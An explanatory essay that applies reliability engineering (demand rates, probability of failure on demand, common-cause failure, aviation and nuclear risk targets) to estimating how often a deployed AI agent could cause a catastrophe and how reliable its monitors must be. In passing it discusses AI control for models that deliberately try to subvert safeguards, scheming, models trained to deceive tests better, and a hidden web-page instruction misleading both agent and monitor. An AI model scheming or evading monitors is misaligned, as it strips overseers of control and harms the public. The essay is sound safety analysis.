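# How many independent chances at catastrophe a deployed AI system gets, and how reliable its safeguards must be

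## The question and the reliability terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, send messages, change records or make payments. Each use of a tool is a tool call. A large agent service makes millions of tool calls, almost all of them harmless. A few come at moments when the agent has so much access that a wrong action could start a catastrophe, for instance when it holds administrator rights over the software that runs a power grid. How reliable the agent and its safeguards must be depends on how often such moments arise and how strongly failures at different moments are correlated. Reliability engineering, which deals with equipment failure in refineries, aircraft and power stations, has methods for such problems, and several writers have recently applied them to AI.

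Suppose that each action has a small probability p of causing a catastrophe, and that the actions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives an observer no information about the outcome of the next. One action passes safely with probability 1 − p, and n actions all pass safely with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

which approaches certainty as n grows, however small p is. With p at one in a million, a thousand actions carry a risk of about 0.1%, a million carry 63%, and five million carry more than 99%. A service that takes a billion actions a year would pass that last mark in under two days.

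The formula is correct, but it may not describe any real service. Most tool calls read a file or run a search and could not lead to a catastrophe whatever the agent did, so they should not be counted in n. Independence is also doubtful, because one model with one set of learned weights takes every action. If a single flaw decides whether all of them go wrong, a million actions are closer to one chance than to a million. The formula is nearly useless until someone works out which events to count and how strongly they are correlated.

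### Demands on a protective system

Engineers face a similar problem with equipment that must act rarely but dependably, such as an emergency shutdown valve on a gas pipeline. In normal operation, the valve stays open while a separate control system keeps the pressure within limits. If that system fails and the pressure rises, sensors detect the rise, a logic unit triggers the response, and the valve must close. *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of teaching notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), defines a *demand* as an event or condition that requires the protective system to act. The *demand rate* is the number of demands per year, regardless of the hours of operation or the volume of gas carried. A valve on a busy pipeline can face a single demand in a decade.

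The *probability of failure on demand*, or PFD, is the probability that the protective system fails to work when a demand comes. For a valve, this depends largely on hidden faults. A valve that has seized open looks just like a working one until somebody tries to close it, so operators test it at fixed intervals. If dangerous faults arise at a rate of λ per year, and operators find and repair them by testing every T years, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 years on average, and the average PFD is about λT/2.

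Multiplying demand rate by PFD gives the *hazardous event frequency*, the expected number of times per year that a demand occurs while the protective system is in a failed state. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* gives an example from the process industry. A protective function develops a dangerous fault once in 25 years and is tested every year, so its PFD is 0.04 × ½ = 0.02. Demands come once in ten years, so the hazardous event frequency is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per year, or once in 500 years.

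That product assumes that each demand is over in a moment. But a fire pump has to start and then keep running, so NTNU adds the chance that it stops partway. A pump with a 2% chance of not starting, and a failure rate of 0.01 per hour during a three-hour fire, fails with a probability of about 2% + 3% = 5%. If a fire breaks out every 20 years, the pump fails to put one out about once in 400 years. The same refinement applies to AI because some harmful actions take time. If an agent's intrusion into a computer network goes on all night, the safeguard has to keep working throughout.

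### Demand modes and integrity levels

The simple product overstates the frequency of hazardous events when demands are frequent. King raises the demand rate in his example to 100 a year without changing the equipment, and the product rises to two hazardous events a year, even though the function fails only once in 25 years. At that rate a demand arrives within days of any fault, so each fault leads to one hazardous event almost at once, and the frequency cannot exceed the failure rate of 0.04 a year. King's corrected formula, λ(1 − e^(−DT/2)), where D is the demand rate, matches the simple product when demands are rare and levels off at the failure rate λ when they are common.

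For this reason engineers sort protective functions by how often they must act. The usual scheme comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, which the International Electrotechnical Commission publishes:

- In *low-demand mode* the function acts only on demand, and demands come no more than once a year.
- In *high-demand mode* the function acts only on demand, and demands come more than once a year.
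- In *continuous mode* the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation, so a dangerous failure leads to a hazard unless something else intervenes.

Chemical-plant protection systems and anti-lock brakes act on demand, while furnace burner control and fly-by-wire flight controls operate continuously, according to the extracts from the standard in Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* The boundary between low and high demand, set at one demand a year, is a convention. Lundteigen and Rausand present it to their students as an open question in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, and note that the low-demand measure can also be used for part of the high-demand range.

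The measure of performance changes with the mode. According to HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator, it is the PFD for low-demand systems and a failure rate per hour for the rest. IEC 61508 has four *safety integrity levels*, each covering a factor of ten:

| Integrity level | Low demand: average PFD | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
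| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The columns lie a factor of 10,000 apart, which is roughly the number of hours in a year.

A manufacturer who claims a level must show evidence about design, production and testing as well as a low failure rate, because some failures are *systematic*. According to NTNU, these follow from a definite cause, such as a design error, and only a change to the design or the procedures removes them. Complex components also face stricter rules on redundancy than simple ones. A component counts as simple only if engineers know its failure modes, can predict its behaviour under faults and have enough failure data. It would be hard to show that a language model meets any of these conditions. A monitor built on one might miss only one test attempt in 500, which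 is within the band for level 2, and still be far from level 2 certification. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the date for the standard's third edition, and the IEC has added a clarification on artificial intelligence to the scope of the draft.

### The same calculation for an AI system

The pipeline had a control system that kept it operating normally and a valve for when that system failed. For an AI agent, the counterpart of the control system is the agent's own restraint. On nearly every occasion when it could do great harm, it doesn't, because it is competent enough to avoid causing harm by mistake and has no inclination to cause it deliberately. The counterpart of the valve is the safeguards around the agent, such as restricted permissions, monitors that screen its actions, and people who must approve them.

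An *opportunity* is an occasion on which the AI system has the access and ability to take an action that could start a catastrophe, and N is the number of opportunities per year. An *attempt* is an opportunity at which the system takes the harmful action, by mistake or on purpose, and a is the probability of an attempt per opportunity. Each attempt is a demand on the safeguards, so the demand rate is N × a. The safeguards fail to stop an attempt with probability m, which is their PFD. Multiplying as for the valve gives the *catastrophe frequency*, the expected number of catastrophes per year:

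F = N × a × m

Because F is an expected number, the formula holds even when the opportunities depend on one another, as long as a is the average over all opportunities and m is the average over the attempts that occur. The condition on m is easy to break. If whatever leads an agent to attempt harm also helps it get past the monitor, a value of m measured on ordinary test cases will be too low. The probability of at least one catastrophe in a year never exceeds F. It is close to F when F is small and catastrophes are independent, but shared causes can make it much lower.

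The demand mode of an AI safeguard depends on how often the agent attempts something catastrophic. A monitor may screen millions of tool calls a day and still be in low-demand mode if the agent makes such an attempt once in ten years. For AI safeguards, King's ceiling applies only to failures that persist. For example, a monitor that an engineer accidentally switched off during an update stays off until somebody notices, like the seized valve. If a working monitor misses one attempt in a hundred, more or less at random, each attempt is a separate chance for it to fail, and the simple product is right at any demand rate.

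Separating a from m also helps define *AI control*, measures intended to prevent catastrophe even if the AI system is trying to cause one. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* frames this as a standard for AI laboratories, whose safety measures should prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if the models are misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) and deliberately try to subvert those measures. An argument from control cannot assume that a is small, so it must rely on a low m and limits on N. The m here is the value for an adversary that looks for gaps in the safeguards, which may be far higher than the value for an unintentional error.

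### Common-cause failure

Adding safeguards may reduce m very little if a single cause can disable them all. NTNU describes a pipeline with three shutdown valves in a row, any one of which can stop the flow. Suppose each valve fails on one demand in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one demand in a million. But if the valves share a hydraulic supply, and dirty fluid in it jams all three on one demand in 1,000, the group fails about once in 1,000 demands, a thousand times as often. A fourth valve on the same supply would make almost no difference.

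This is a *common-cause failure*, in which a single cause makes several components fail, or makes one system fail on several occasions. The guidelines to IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) include an annex on how to quantify the effect for hardware. In an AI system, a hidden instruction in a web page could mislead both an agent and its monitor because the developer built them on the same model. The same instruction could mislead the agent again at its next thousand opportunities.

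### A running example

The service in this table is invented, and so are all its inputs but one.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per year | 1 billion | invented |
| Share of tool calls that are irreversible | 0.8% | measured |
| Share of irreversible calls that are critical | 1 in 10,000 | invented |
| Probability of an attempt per opportunity, a | 1 in 10,000 | invented |
| PFD of the single safeguard, m | 1 in 100 | invented |
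| Target for F | at most 1 in 10,000 per year | invented |

The measured share comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which customers build on its models, and used its model Claude to classify them. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Emailing a customer counted as irreversible, so the example needs a further, invented factor to get from irreversible calls to critical ones. The figure is a reasonable starting point only for an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it covers one provider over a few months, Claude classified each call without seeing the longer sequence it belonged to, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

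Of a billion calls a year, 0.8%, or 8 million, are irreversible. One in 10,000 of those is an opportunity for catastrophe, so N = 800 a year. If one in 10,000 opportunities leads to an attempt, the demand rate is 800 × 1/10,000 = 0.08 attempts a year, or one every twelve and a half years, so the safeguard works in low-demand mode. If the safeguard fails to stop 1 in 100 attempts (m = 0.01), the catastrophe rate is F = 0.0008 per year, or one in 1,250 years, which is eight times the target rate.

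With these inputs, the result also depends heavily on n in the opening formula. The chance that a given opportunity ends in catastrophe is a × m, or one in a million. Over 800 opportunities, the risk is 0.08% a year. Applying the same probability to all 8 million irreversible calls would give 99.97%. The example does poorly by the standard of AI control, though, because if the agent made an attempt at every opportunity, the same safeguard would let through eight catastrophes a year, unless the operators reacted to the hundreds of attempts it blocked.

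### How the reasoning reached AI

Hendrycks's textbook chapter *Safety Engineering* places AI safety within the field that manages the risks of aircraft and nuclear plants, and stresses events of low probability and high impact. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) as outsiders to AI with long experience of critical software. They recommend guards, which are simple external checkers that engineers can verify even though nobody understands the learned model in detail. They also warn that minor risks may become intolerable at vast scale, and that engineers can't simply assume that differently built components fail independently.

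In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, published a review by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* begins with the practice of stating risk per year, which keeps likelihoods comparable, and then distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A flat tyre on the road is evident at once, but a flat spare or a refinery valve stuck open stays hidden until it is needed. The engineer worries that training a model to pass tests for deception may also train it to deceive better, which would turn evident failures into hidden ones. In the terms used here, the estimate of *a* would fall while *a* itself stayed the same or rose.

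The review also compares AI with industrial hazards, using a 2023 survey in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The engineer concedes that this figure covers the whole field, not one project's annual risk, so it cannot be used as F. A stronger point is that mature industries routinely report their *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all safeguards, to decision-makers. The engineer knew of no major AI laboratory that had published anything like a concrete estimate of its own.

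In 2026, researchers turned to measuring reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which they defined as consistent, robust and predictable behaviour. They kept safety out of the overall score because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would still have a good average. They also left out adversarial attacks and value alignment, so their results apply to mistakes and hardly at all to deliberate attempts to cause harm. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, identified a more basic gap. Operators rarely record exposure, such as the number of tool calls or hours of work behind a list of incidents, although makers of self-driving cars do log their mileage.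 Without a record of exposure, a count of failures cannot be converted into a rate.

Steven Byrnes doubts that AI safety can borrow the methods of high-reliability engineering. His *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* argues that such engineering depends on knowing exactly what a device should do, in which conditions, and why it works. He thinks nobody could write that specification for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that founds and runs a company, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. One commenter replied that engineers could still aim for high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate for a single pass of a model against certain hacks. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. He wants the same rigour for AGI but thinks nobody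 yet knows how to achieve it. His objection applies mainly to a and m, which testers measure under conditions they choose. It applies less to N for a service whose operator can list the agent's tools and permissions.

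## Setting a tolerable frequency and deriving the required reliability

The running example sets a target of at most one catastrophe in 10,000 years. This target means little until someone decides what counts as a catastrophe, what period the target covers and which systems it applies to. These choices can change the required reliability by a factor of hundreds.

### What a target covers

Defining the event is hard. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a guideline that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but left the term undefined. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the staff then tried defining it as a release big enough to cause an early death outside the site. By 1993 they had concluded that a limit of one in a million would be several orders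 of magnitude stricter than the health goals behind the guideline, however they defined the release, and the Commission let them stop work on a definition. Regulators later settled on a *large early release*, which escapes before people nearby can evacuate.

"Catastrophe" is at least as vague for an AI agent. A usable definition might be "a blackout that cuts off a million people for a day", which investigators could recognise afterwards. The target and the number of opportunities N must use the same definition, because more opportunities count when the threshold for harm is lower. An operator can also count an earlier event, as nuclear regulators do with reactor core damage, even though it need not lead to a release. For an agent on a power grid, that event might be taking unauthorised control of the switching software, whether or not a blackout follows.

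The same risk can look lax or strict depending on the period over which it is stated. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) compares safety thresholds across seven fields. The design target for US bridges allows a failure probability of about 1 in 4,300 over a typical service life of 75 years, or 1 in 320,000 per year.

If a target limits the chance of catastrophe per model, the total risk still grows as developers replace models, often within months. Ten models in succession, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe over its working life, add up to about a 1 in 1,000 chance. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a similar problem in workplaces. The regulator assesses the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, because otherwise an employer could keep each worker's exposure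 short by regularly dismissing and replacing people, while the machine stayed as dangerous as before.

The number of services matters just as much. A company that runs ten services like the one in the running example, each exactly on target, should expect one catastrophe every 1,000 years. With twenty such companies, the world should expect one every 50 years. Expected numbers add, so this holds even if the services share causes of failure. If the target for the whole world were 1 in 10,000 per year, split equally among those 200 services, each service's target would be 1 in 2 million per year. No company can work out its share alone, because it doesn't control how many other services there are.

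The target in the running example covers one service for one calendar year, whichever models power it.

### Figures from aviation, nuclear power and the process industry

Civil aviation has the best-known figure for a tolerable frequency. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition should have an average probability of about 1 in a billion or less per flight hour.

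The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a few rough assumptions. In the 1960s the British authorities certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at one per million flight hours. They estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. It proved impractical to check that total by adding up every hazard, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours.

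FAA also requires that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. A manufacturer that calculates a probability of 1 in a billion still fails to meet the standard if experience shows that the catastrophic condition can occur. FAA states that the figures are not goals for the accident rate. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, which would surely include language models, it accepts a disciplined development process as a way of limiting design errors, but this process does not produce a failure probability.

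A target per flight hour also lets the expected number of accidents grow with traffic. With a target of one in ten million, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would have one systems-related catastrophe a year on average. A target per tool call would likewise let the expected number of AI catastrophes grow with use, which is a good reason to set the target per year instead.

Nuclear regulators express tolerable accident frequencies per reactor-year. The NRC uses 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release. These figures rest on a health goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for an average person living near the plant. In Zamalloa-Chion's table, national limits for a large release range from 1 in 100,000 per year in the United States and Japan to 1 in 10 million in Russia.

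No single number governs the process industry. Companies set their own frequency targets for particular accidents, and regulators judge the overall risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, dealt with British sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. It divides the risk to an individual into three bands:

- *Intolerable* risk, which the operator must reduce almost regardless of cost.
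- Risk that is *tolerable if ALARP*, meaning as low as reasonably practicable. The operator must adopt every reasonable safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.
- *Broadly acceptable* risk, for which up-to-date standards and good practice are enough.

An operator in the middle band still has a duty to reduce risk. HSE mentions a suggestion that a measure's cost might have to reach ten times its benefit before an operator near the intolerable limit could refuse it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost £10 billion and a measure would lower its frequency by 1 in 20,000 per year (both figures are invented). The benefit would be £500,000 a year, so an operator near the limit might have to spend up to £5 million a year on the measure.

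### What exists for AI

As of December 2026, no government appears to have set a maximum frequency for catastrophes caused by AI systems, and no leading developer appears to have adopted one. Developers' policies have tended to name capabilities that call for stronger safeguards, without quantifying the risk that remains once those safeguards are in place. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment to keep risks below acceptable levels but did not say what those levels were.

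*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include *safety cases* in their policies. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Safety engineers normally set the acceptable level of risk when writing one.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggested in early 2025 that a "high-assurance" safety case might require keeping the existential risk from one AI company, over its whole lifetime, below 0.25%. He called the figure a guess, based partly on a comparison with ordinary death rates, and had some sympathy for 1%. Ideally, he wrote, companies would divide a single industry-wide risk budget of about that size. A service with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year would use up 0.25% in 25 years, and ten such services would do so in two and a half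 years. This comparison is only of scale, since Greenblatt's figure concerns threats to humanity's survival and the running example concerns smaller disasters.

### Working backwards from the target

Since F = N × a × m, a target of 1 in 10,000 per year over 800 opportunities allows

a × m ≤ (1/10,000) ÷ 800 = 1.25 in 10 million

The invented inputs exceed that limit eightfold. The operator can close the gap by improving the agent, the safeguard or both:

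| Where the burden falls | a | m | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better safeguard, same agent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 800 | 0.08 |
| Better agent, same safeguard | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| Equal shares | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 2,800 | 0.28 |
| AI control, with an attempt at every opportunity | 1 | 1 in 8 million | 800 |
| No safeguard | 1 in 8 million | 1 | 0.0001 |

Another option is to leave a and m alone and withdraw enough permissions to cut N from 800 to 100.

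Every row meets the target, but some would be much harder to prove than others. NRC's advisory committee faced this problem with nuclear reactors in 1980, when it proposed separate limits for melting fuel and for a large release once fuel has melted. The committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that large-scale melting was much rarer than 1 in 10,000 per year, because sabotage, earthquakes and other events can cause multiple failures. NRC later adopted a similar split for new designs, allowing containment to fail in at most one in ten core-damage accidents. Two moderate reliability claims are easier to defend than one extreme claim, provided that the safeguards don't fail together.

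The FAA also limits each part separately. When a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which can stay hidden for more than one flight, the hidden failure may have a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. Once it has happened, the remaining risk must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. In a worked example, a hidden fault with a probability of 4 in 1,000 combines with an active failure at 2.5 in 10 million. The product is 1 in a billion, but the design fails because the hidden fault is too likely. If an AI operator required m to be at most 1 in 1,000 regardless of how well the agent behaved, only the equal-shares and AI-control rows would pass, and the first row would narrowly fail.

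Uncertainty about a makes the requirement on m stricter. NRC's 1986 policy compares mean estimates with its goals, and a mean is sensitive to unlikely but bad possibilities. Suppose evaluators are 99% sure that the agent makes an attempt at one opportunity in a million, but see a 1% chance that it would make one at every opportunity. The mean value of a is then about 1 in 100, nearly all of it from the 1% case. So m must be about 1 in 80,000, ignoring the possibility that operators notice the attempts and shut the agent down.

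### When PFD is the wrong measure

These calculations treat m as a probability of failure on demand. When demands come often, engineers may use dangerous failures per hour instead, and the choice can change what they have to build. In *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) note that IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, permits either measure in high-demand mode but does not explain how to choose between them.

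Lundteigen and colleagues give the example of a drum that collects gas on its way to a flare. When the pressure reaches a set point, an instrumented function must open a valve, and if it fails, a mechanical device should open at a slightly higher pressure. The target is one accident in 10,000 years, and the figures imply that the mechanical device fails on one demand in 100. With two demands a year, the instrumented function needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005, which is integrity level 2, but with 20 demands a year it needs 0.0005, which is level 3. To reach 0.0005 with the same hardware, the operator would have to test it 36 times a year instead of about four, and they warn that so much testing would wear the equipment out.

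Expressed as a failure rate, the same target allows 0.01 dangerous failures a year, or about 1.1 per million hours, however often demands come. That is only level 1, but the hardware in the example still misses the limit because it fails 4.1 times per million hours. The basic formula gives no credit for extra testing, so the engineer would have to buy better parts, whereas under the other measure the engineer would test more often.

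Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls the distinction between low and high demand somewhat arbitrary. He derives an average PFD that accounts for the demand rate, assuming that each demand also serves as a test. He recommends this PFD or the *hazard rate*, another name for the hazardous event frequency, for both low and high demand. He considers failures per hour most relevant to continuous mode.

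His assumption suits a valve better than an AI monitor, because an operator soon finds out when a valve stays shut that should have opened, but nobody may learn for months that a monitor passed a harmful action as harmless. Demands on the monitor therefore can't be relied on as tests. Deliberate tests are easy to run and cause no wear. An operator can send a dummy harmful call through the monitor every hour, which will show whether the monitor is running but not whether it would catch a new kind of attack.

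The operator of an AI service should therefore calculate the risks from misjudgements and outages separately. PFD remains the right measure for misjudgements, but the risk from outages depends on how soon someone notices them. Suppose the monitor in the running example silently stops once a year and the operator checks it weekly (these figures are also invented). It is then down for half a week on average, about 1% of the year. At 0.08 attempts a year, outages alone would cause nearly eight times the tolerable number of catastrophes. Hourly checks would reduce this to about a twentieth of the tolerable number.

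If the agent made an attempt at all 800 opportunities, simple multiplication would give nearly eight catastrophes a year from outages with weekly checks. The true figure would be closer to one if the first catastrophe led the operator to repair the monitor.

Some agents, such as one that balances the load on a power grid minute by minute, work in continuous mode and have no separate opportunities to count. For these agents, a target of 1 in 10,000 per year means about 1.1 in 100 million per hour.

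### The dispute over numerical targets

Critics say that numerical targets encourage false precision. Zamalloa-Chion, who collected many such thresholds, would prefer abundant caution and risk kept as low as reasonably practicable. He does not want AI laboratories to make "clever arguments" that the chance of doom is one in ten billion, or regulation that requires fake low probabilities.

Regulators with decades of experience share some of this distrust. In 1990 the NRC's commissioners decided that the uncertainties were too large to use numerical risk objectives as licensing standards, although a sample of plants appeared to do better than the health goals required. They instead used the goals to judge the regulations as a whole. The HSE expects good practice whatever the risk estimate, and where the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, it assumes the event will happen and concentrates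 on the consequences. The FAA exempts certain emergency-evacuation equipment from its probability requirements because too many factors can lead to an evacuation, and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. An AI regulator could similarly require limits on an agent's permissions without asking for a value of *a*.

One problem with "as low as reasonably practicable" is that people can argue endlessly about what is reasonable. In 2026 the NRC proposed dropping a similar principle from its radiation-protection rules and relying on fixed dose limits, because it said the principle can add cost and complexity without a measurable gain in safety. Unlike a radiation dose, however, the frequency of an accident that has never happened can't be measured. The NRC is also still pursuing numerical objectives for accidents, and in August 2026 it invited comments on *Comprehensive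 Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide for reactor operators.

Greenblatt's doubts are more practical. He gave AI companies less than a 20% chance of making high-assurance safety cases if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. They would need to protect the model against theft by the most capable states, and he thought no company was likely to manage that in time. They would also need to rule out *scheming*, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Even with unusually favorable evidence, he could imagine still putting the probability of scheming at 3%. Getting the risk from 3% down to 0.25% would take a twelvefold reduction from control measures or further evidence. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that control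 measures could not achieve even a tenfold reduction without too great a burden.

He also expected companies to carry on without such a case, because a pause of several years would leave them unable to compete. In many circumstances he would not want a relatively responsible company to pause, since it could use its models to reduce the risk from others. He therefore preferred risk analysis, especially work that could produce clear evidence of danger.

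Feakins and colleagues respond to his related criticism that safety cases distort how developers think and that developers should collect evidence instead. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, gathered from the start of development until the system is retired. They blame AI researchers for a weaker version, in which a system counts as safe to release because the developer's tests found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test flights didn't crash.

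A target can also be useful when nobody can show that a system meets it. In 1979 NRC's advisory committee accepted that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but still thought numerical goals would give that judgement a yardstick. In the running example, an operator who relies on a better agent must show that a is at most 1 in 80,000, which would take hundreds of thousands of clean trials. With that target, the operator can see that ten thousand clean trials are too few, even though they would otherwise look impressive.

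That doesn't answer Greenblatt's point about incentives, because a company can see that it has missed the target and release the system anyway. Aviation deals with this by leaving the decision to the FAA, which doesn't issue a certificate to an aircraft maker that cannot satisfy it.

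## Counting the opportunities for catastrophic action

The operator has to choose a unit before counting opportunities, because the limit on a × m depends on N. In the running example, the limit is 1.25 in 10 million because N is 800. If the operator counted all billion tool calls instead, the limit would be more than a million times stricter for the same service and the same target.

### Units of counting

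Providers charge for AI by the *token*, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes, so token counts are the easiest figures to find. OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, handled 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, nearly 25 times its January total, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). Accounts classed as agentic produced 76% of those tokens, up from 8% a year earlier. Duprey's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) put agents' token use at five times that of humans. A Tencent executive put China's use at more than 500 trillion tokens a day by July, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China's 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026).

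Agent use is growing fast, but tokens measure computing work, and the number of actions behind them is unknown. An agent may reread its whole history before each tool call. OpenRouter's agentic traffic for October, about 600 trillion tokens, would be 600 billion tool calls at 1,000 tokens each, or 6 billion at 100,000 each.

*Tool calls* are a better unit, because an agent affects the world mainly through its tools and the operator already logs the calls. However, a call that reads a calendar counts as much as one that opens a dam's gates. Long jobs also dominate the total, since a programming job may take hundreds of calls and a payment only one. Counting *tasks* avoids that problem and suits harms that take a whole task to carry out, such as hiding a flaw in software, but one task may contain no dangerous moments and another fifty.

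The number of *running copies* shows how many agents could act at once and how many need supervision, but not what they can access or how long each one runs. The natural unit for access is the *deployment*, a system set up for a particular purpose with particular tools. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a system's situation by its deployment context, its affordances (its resources and opportunities for affecting the world) and its permissions. Deployments that match on all three can still differ a thousandfold in traffic.

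Counting *model versions* highlights flaws that many agents share. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that many agents run on the same models, so an alignment failure in a popular model affects every agent built on it. But a version count gives the same weight to a model that writes birthday cards as to one that runs a power station.

Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists eight *pathways* to catastrophic harm and rates most of them by how many harmful actions they would require and how complex those actions would be. A list of pathways can include dangers that have never appeared in logs, but it leaves out any that nobody thought of. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post on the company's August 2026 report, Anthropic gives unlisted pathways a separate term in its risk model and argues that the term is small.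 The blogger found this argument unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that the company tried its best to think of other pathways.

### From all actions to critical ones

Some safety equipment also does routine work, and engineers have had to separate its dangerous demands from its routine ones. *Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?* (Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand, 2011) discusses the blowout preventer, which seals an oil well if oil or gas starts to escape. Drilling crews also use its clamps to hold up the drill pipe during ordinary work. The total demand rate is the sum of *critical demands*, when the well is flowing out of control, and *non-critical demands*, when the crew only needs to hang the pipe. The total can exceed one a year, which is high-demand mode under IEC 61508, even though critical demands are rare. Jin and colleagues recommend using the probability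 of failure on demand (PFD) in such cases because they consider the hourly failure rate too conservative.

An AI safeguard is in much the same position. Suppose the agent in the running example takes a harmful action on 1 in 10,000 of its irreversible calls, whether or not the harm could be catastrophic. The safeguard then faces about fifteen harmful actions a week, but a potentially catastrophic one only every twelve and a half years.

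Jin and colleagues ask whether routine demands on a safeguard can replace tests of it. Routine demands can partly replace tests if an inspection follows each one, but hanging a pipe from the clamps won't show whether the clamps leak when closed. Fifteen misdirected emails a week would likewise show only that a monitor is running, as would the dummy calls an operator might send through it.

To find the critical opportunities, an operator can apply a series of filters:

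1. Count all the agent's actions in a year.
2. Keep those that nobody can reverse.
3. Of these, keep the ones for which the agent has enough access to start a catastrophe, as the target defines it.
4. Discard those whose effects a later step would undo in time.

Reversibility is hard to judge. An engineer can close a firewall port in seconds, but an intruder may already have used it to copy everything. A classifier that looked only at the call to open the port would probably mark it as reversible. In the running example, the operator discards 992 million calls as reversible. If one in a million of those could start a catastrophe, N would rise by 992 and more than double. A safer rule is to check access for every call that touches any system on a short high-stakes list, however reversible the call appears.

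For the access filter, Stix and colleagues suggest considering every action an affordance could enable and its possible consequences. This is manageable for a tool that transfers money up to a fixed limit, but much harder for a web browser or a command line, where an agent can do whatever the account it uses allows.

Stein's data show use shifting towards these broader tools. He collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the most common open standard for connecting agents to software. Action tools, which change something outside the agent rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% to 65% of use, mainly because of general-purpose tools such as those that control a browser. He also graded tools by the occupations they support, using a US government scale from 0 to 100 for the impact of a worker's decisions, and treated scores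 above 75 as high stakes. Most action tools were rated medium, though tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

An operator could use such grades to shortlist tools for closer inspection. But the grades can't supply N, because Stein tracked downloads but not whether anyone used the tools, and because the same email tool can send a lunch invitation or an order to shut down a reactor.

Logs record when the agent's work called for a critical action, which is when a mistake could be catastrophic. But an agent that wanted to cause harm could act whenever it had dangerous access, for example by misusing administrator rights it held while reading a harmless file. For deliberate harm, the operator should therefore count each period of dangerous access as one opportunity, however many calls it contains. In the running example, the two counts are the same because the agent is assumed to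 receive dangerous access for one critical call at a time and lose it straight afterwards.

The last filter, for later correction, overlaps with m. Suppose a bank's staff can recall a mistaken payment before it settles. If they always succeed, the operator can leave such payments out of N. If they succeed nine times in ten, the payments belong in N, and the one-in-ten failure belongs in m. Dropping the payments from N and also lowering m because of the recalls would count the same protection twice. Timing matters too, because asking a person after an irreversible action only notifies them and gives them no control, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agentic AI, points out.

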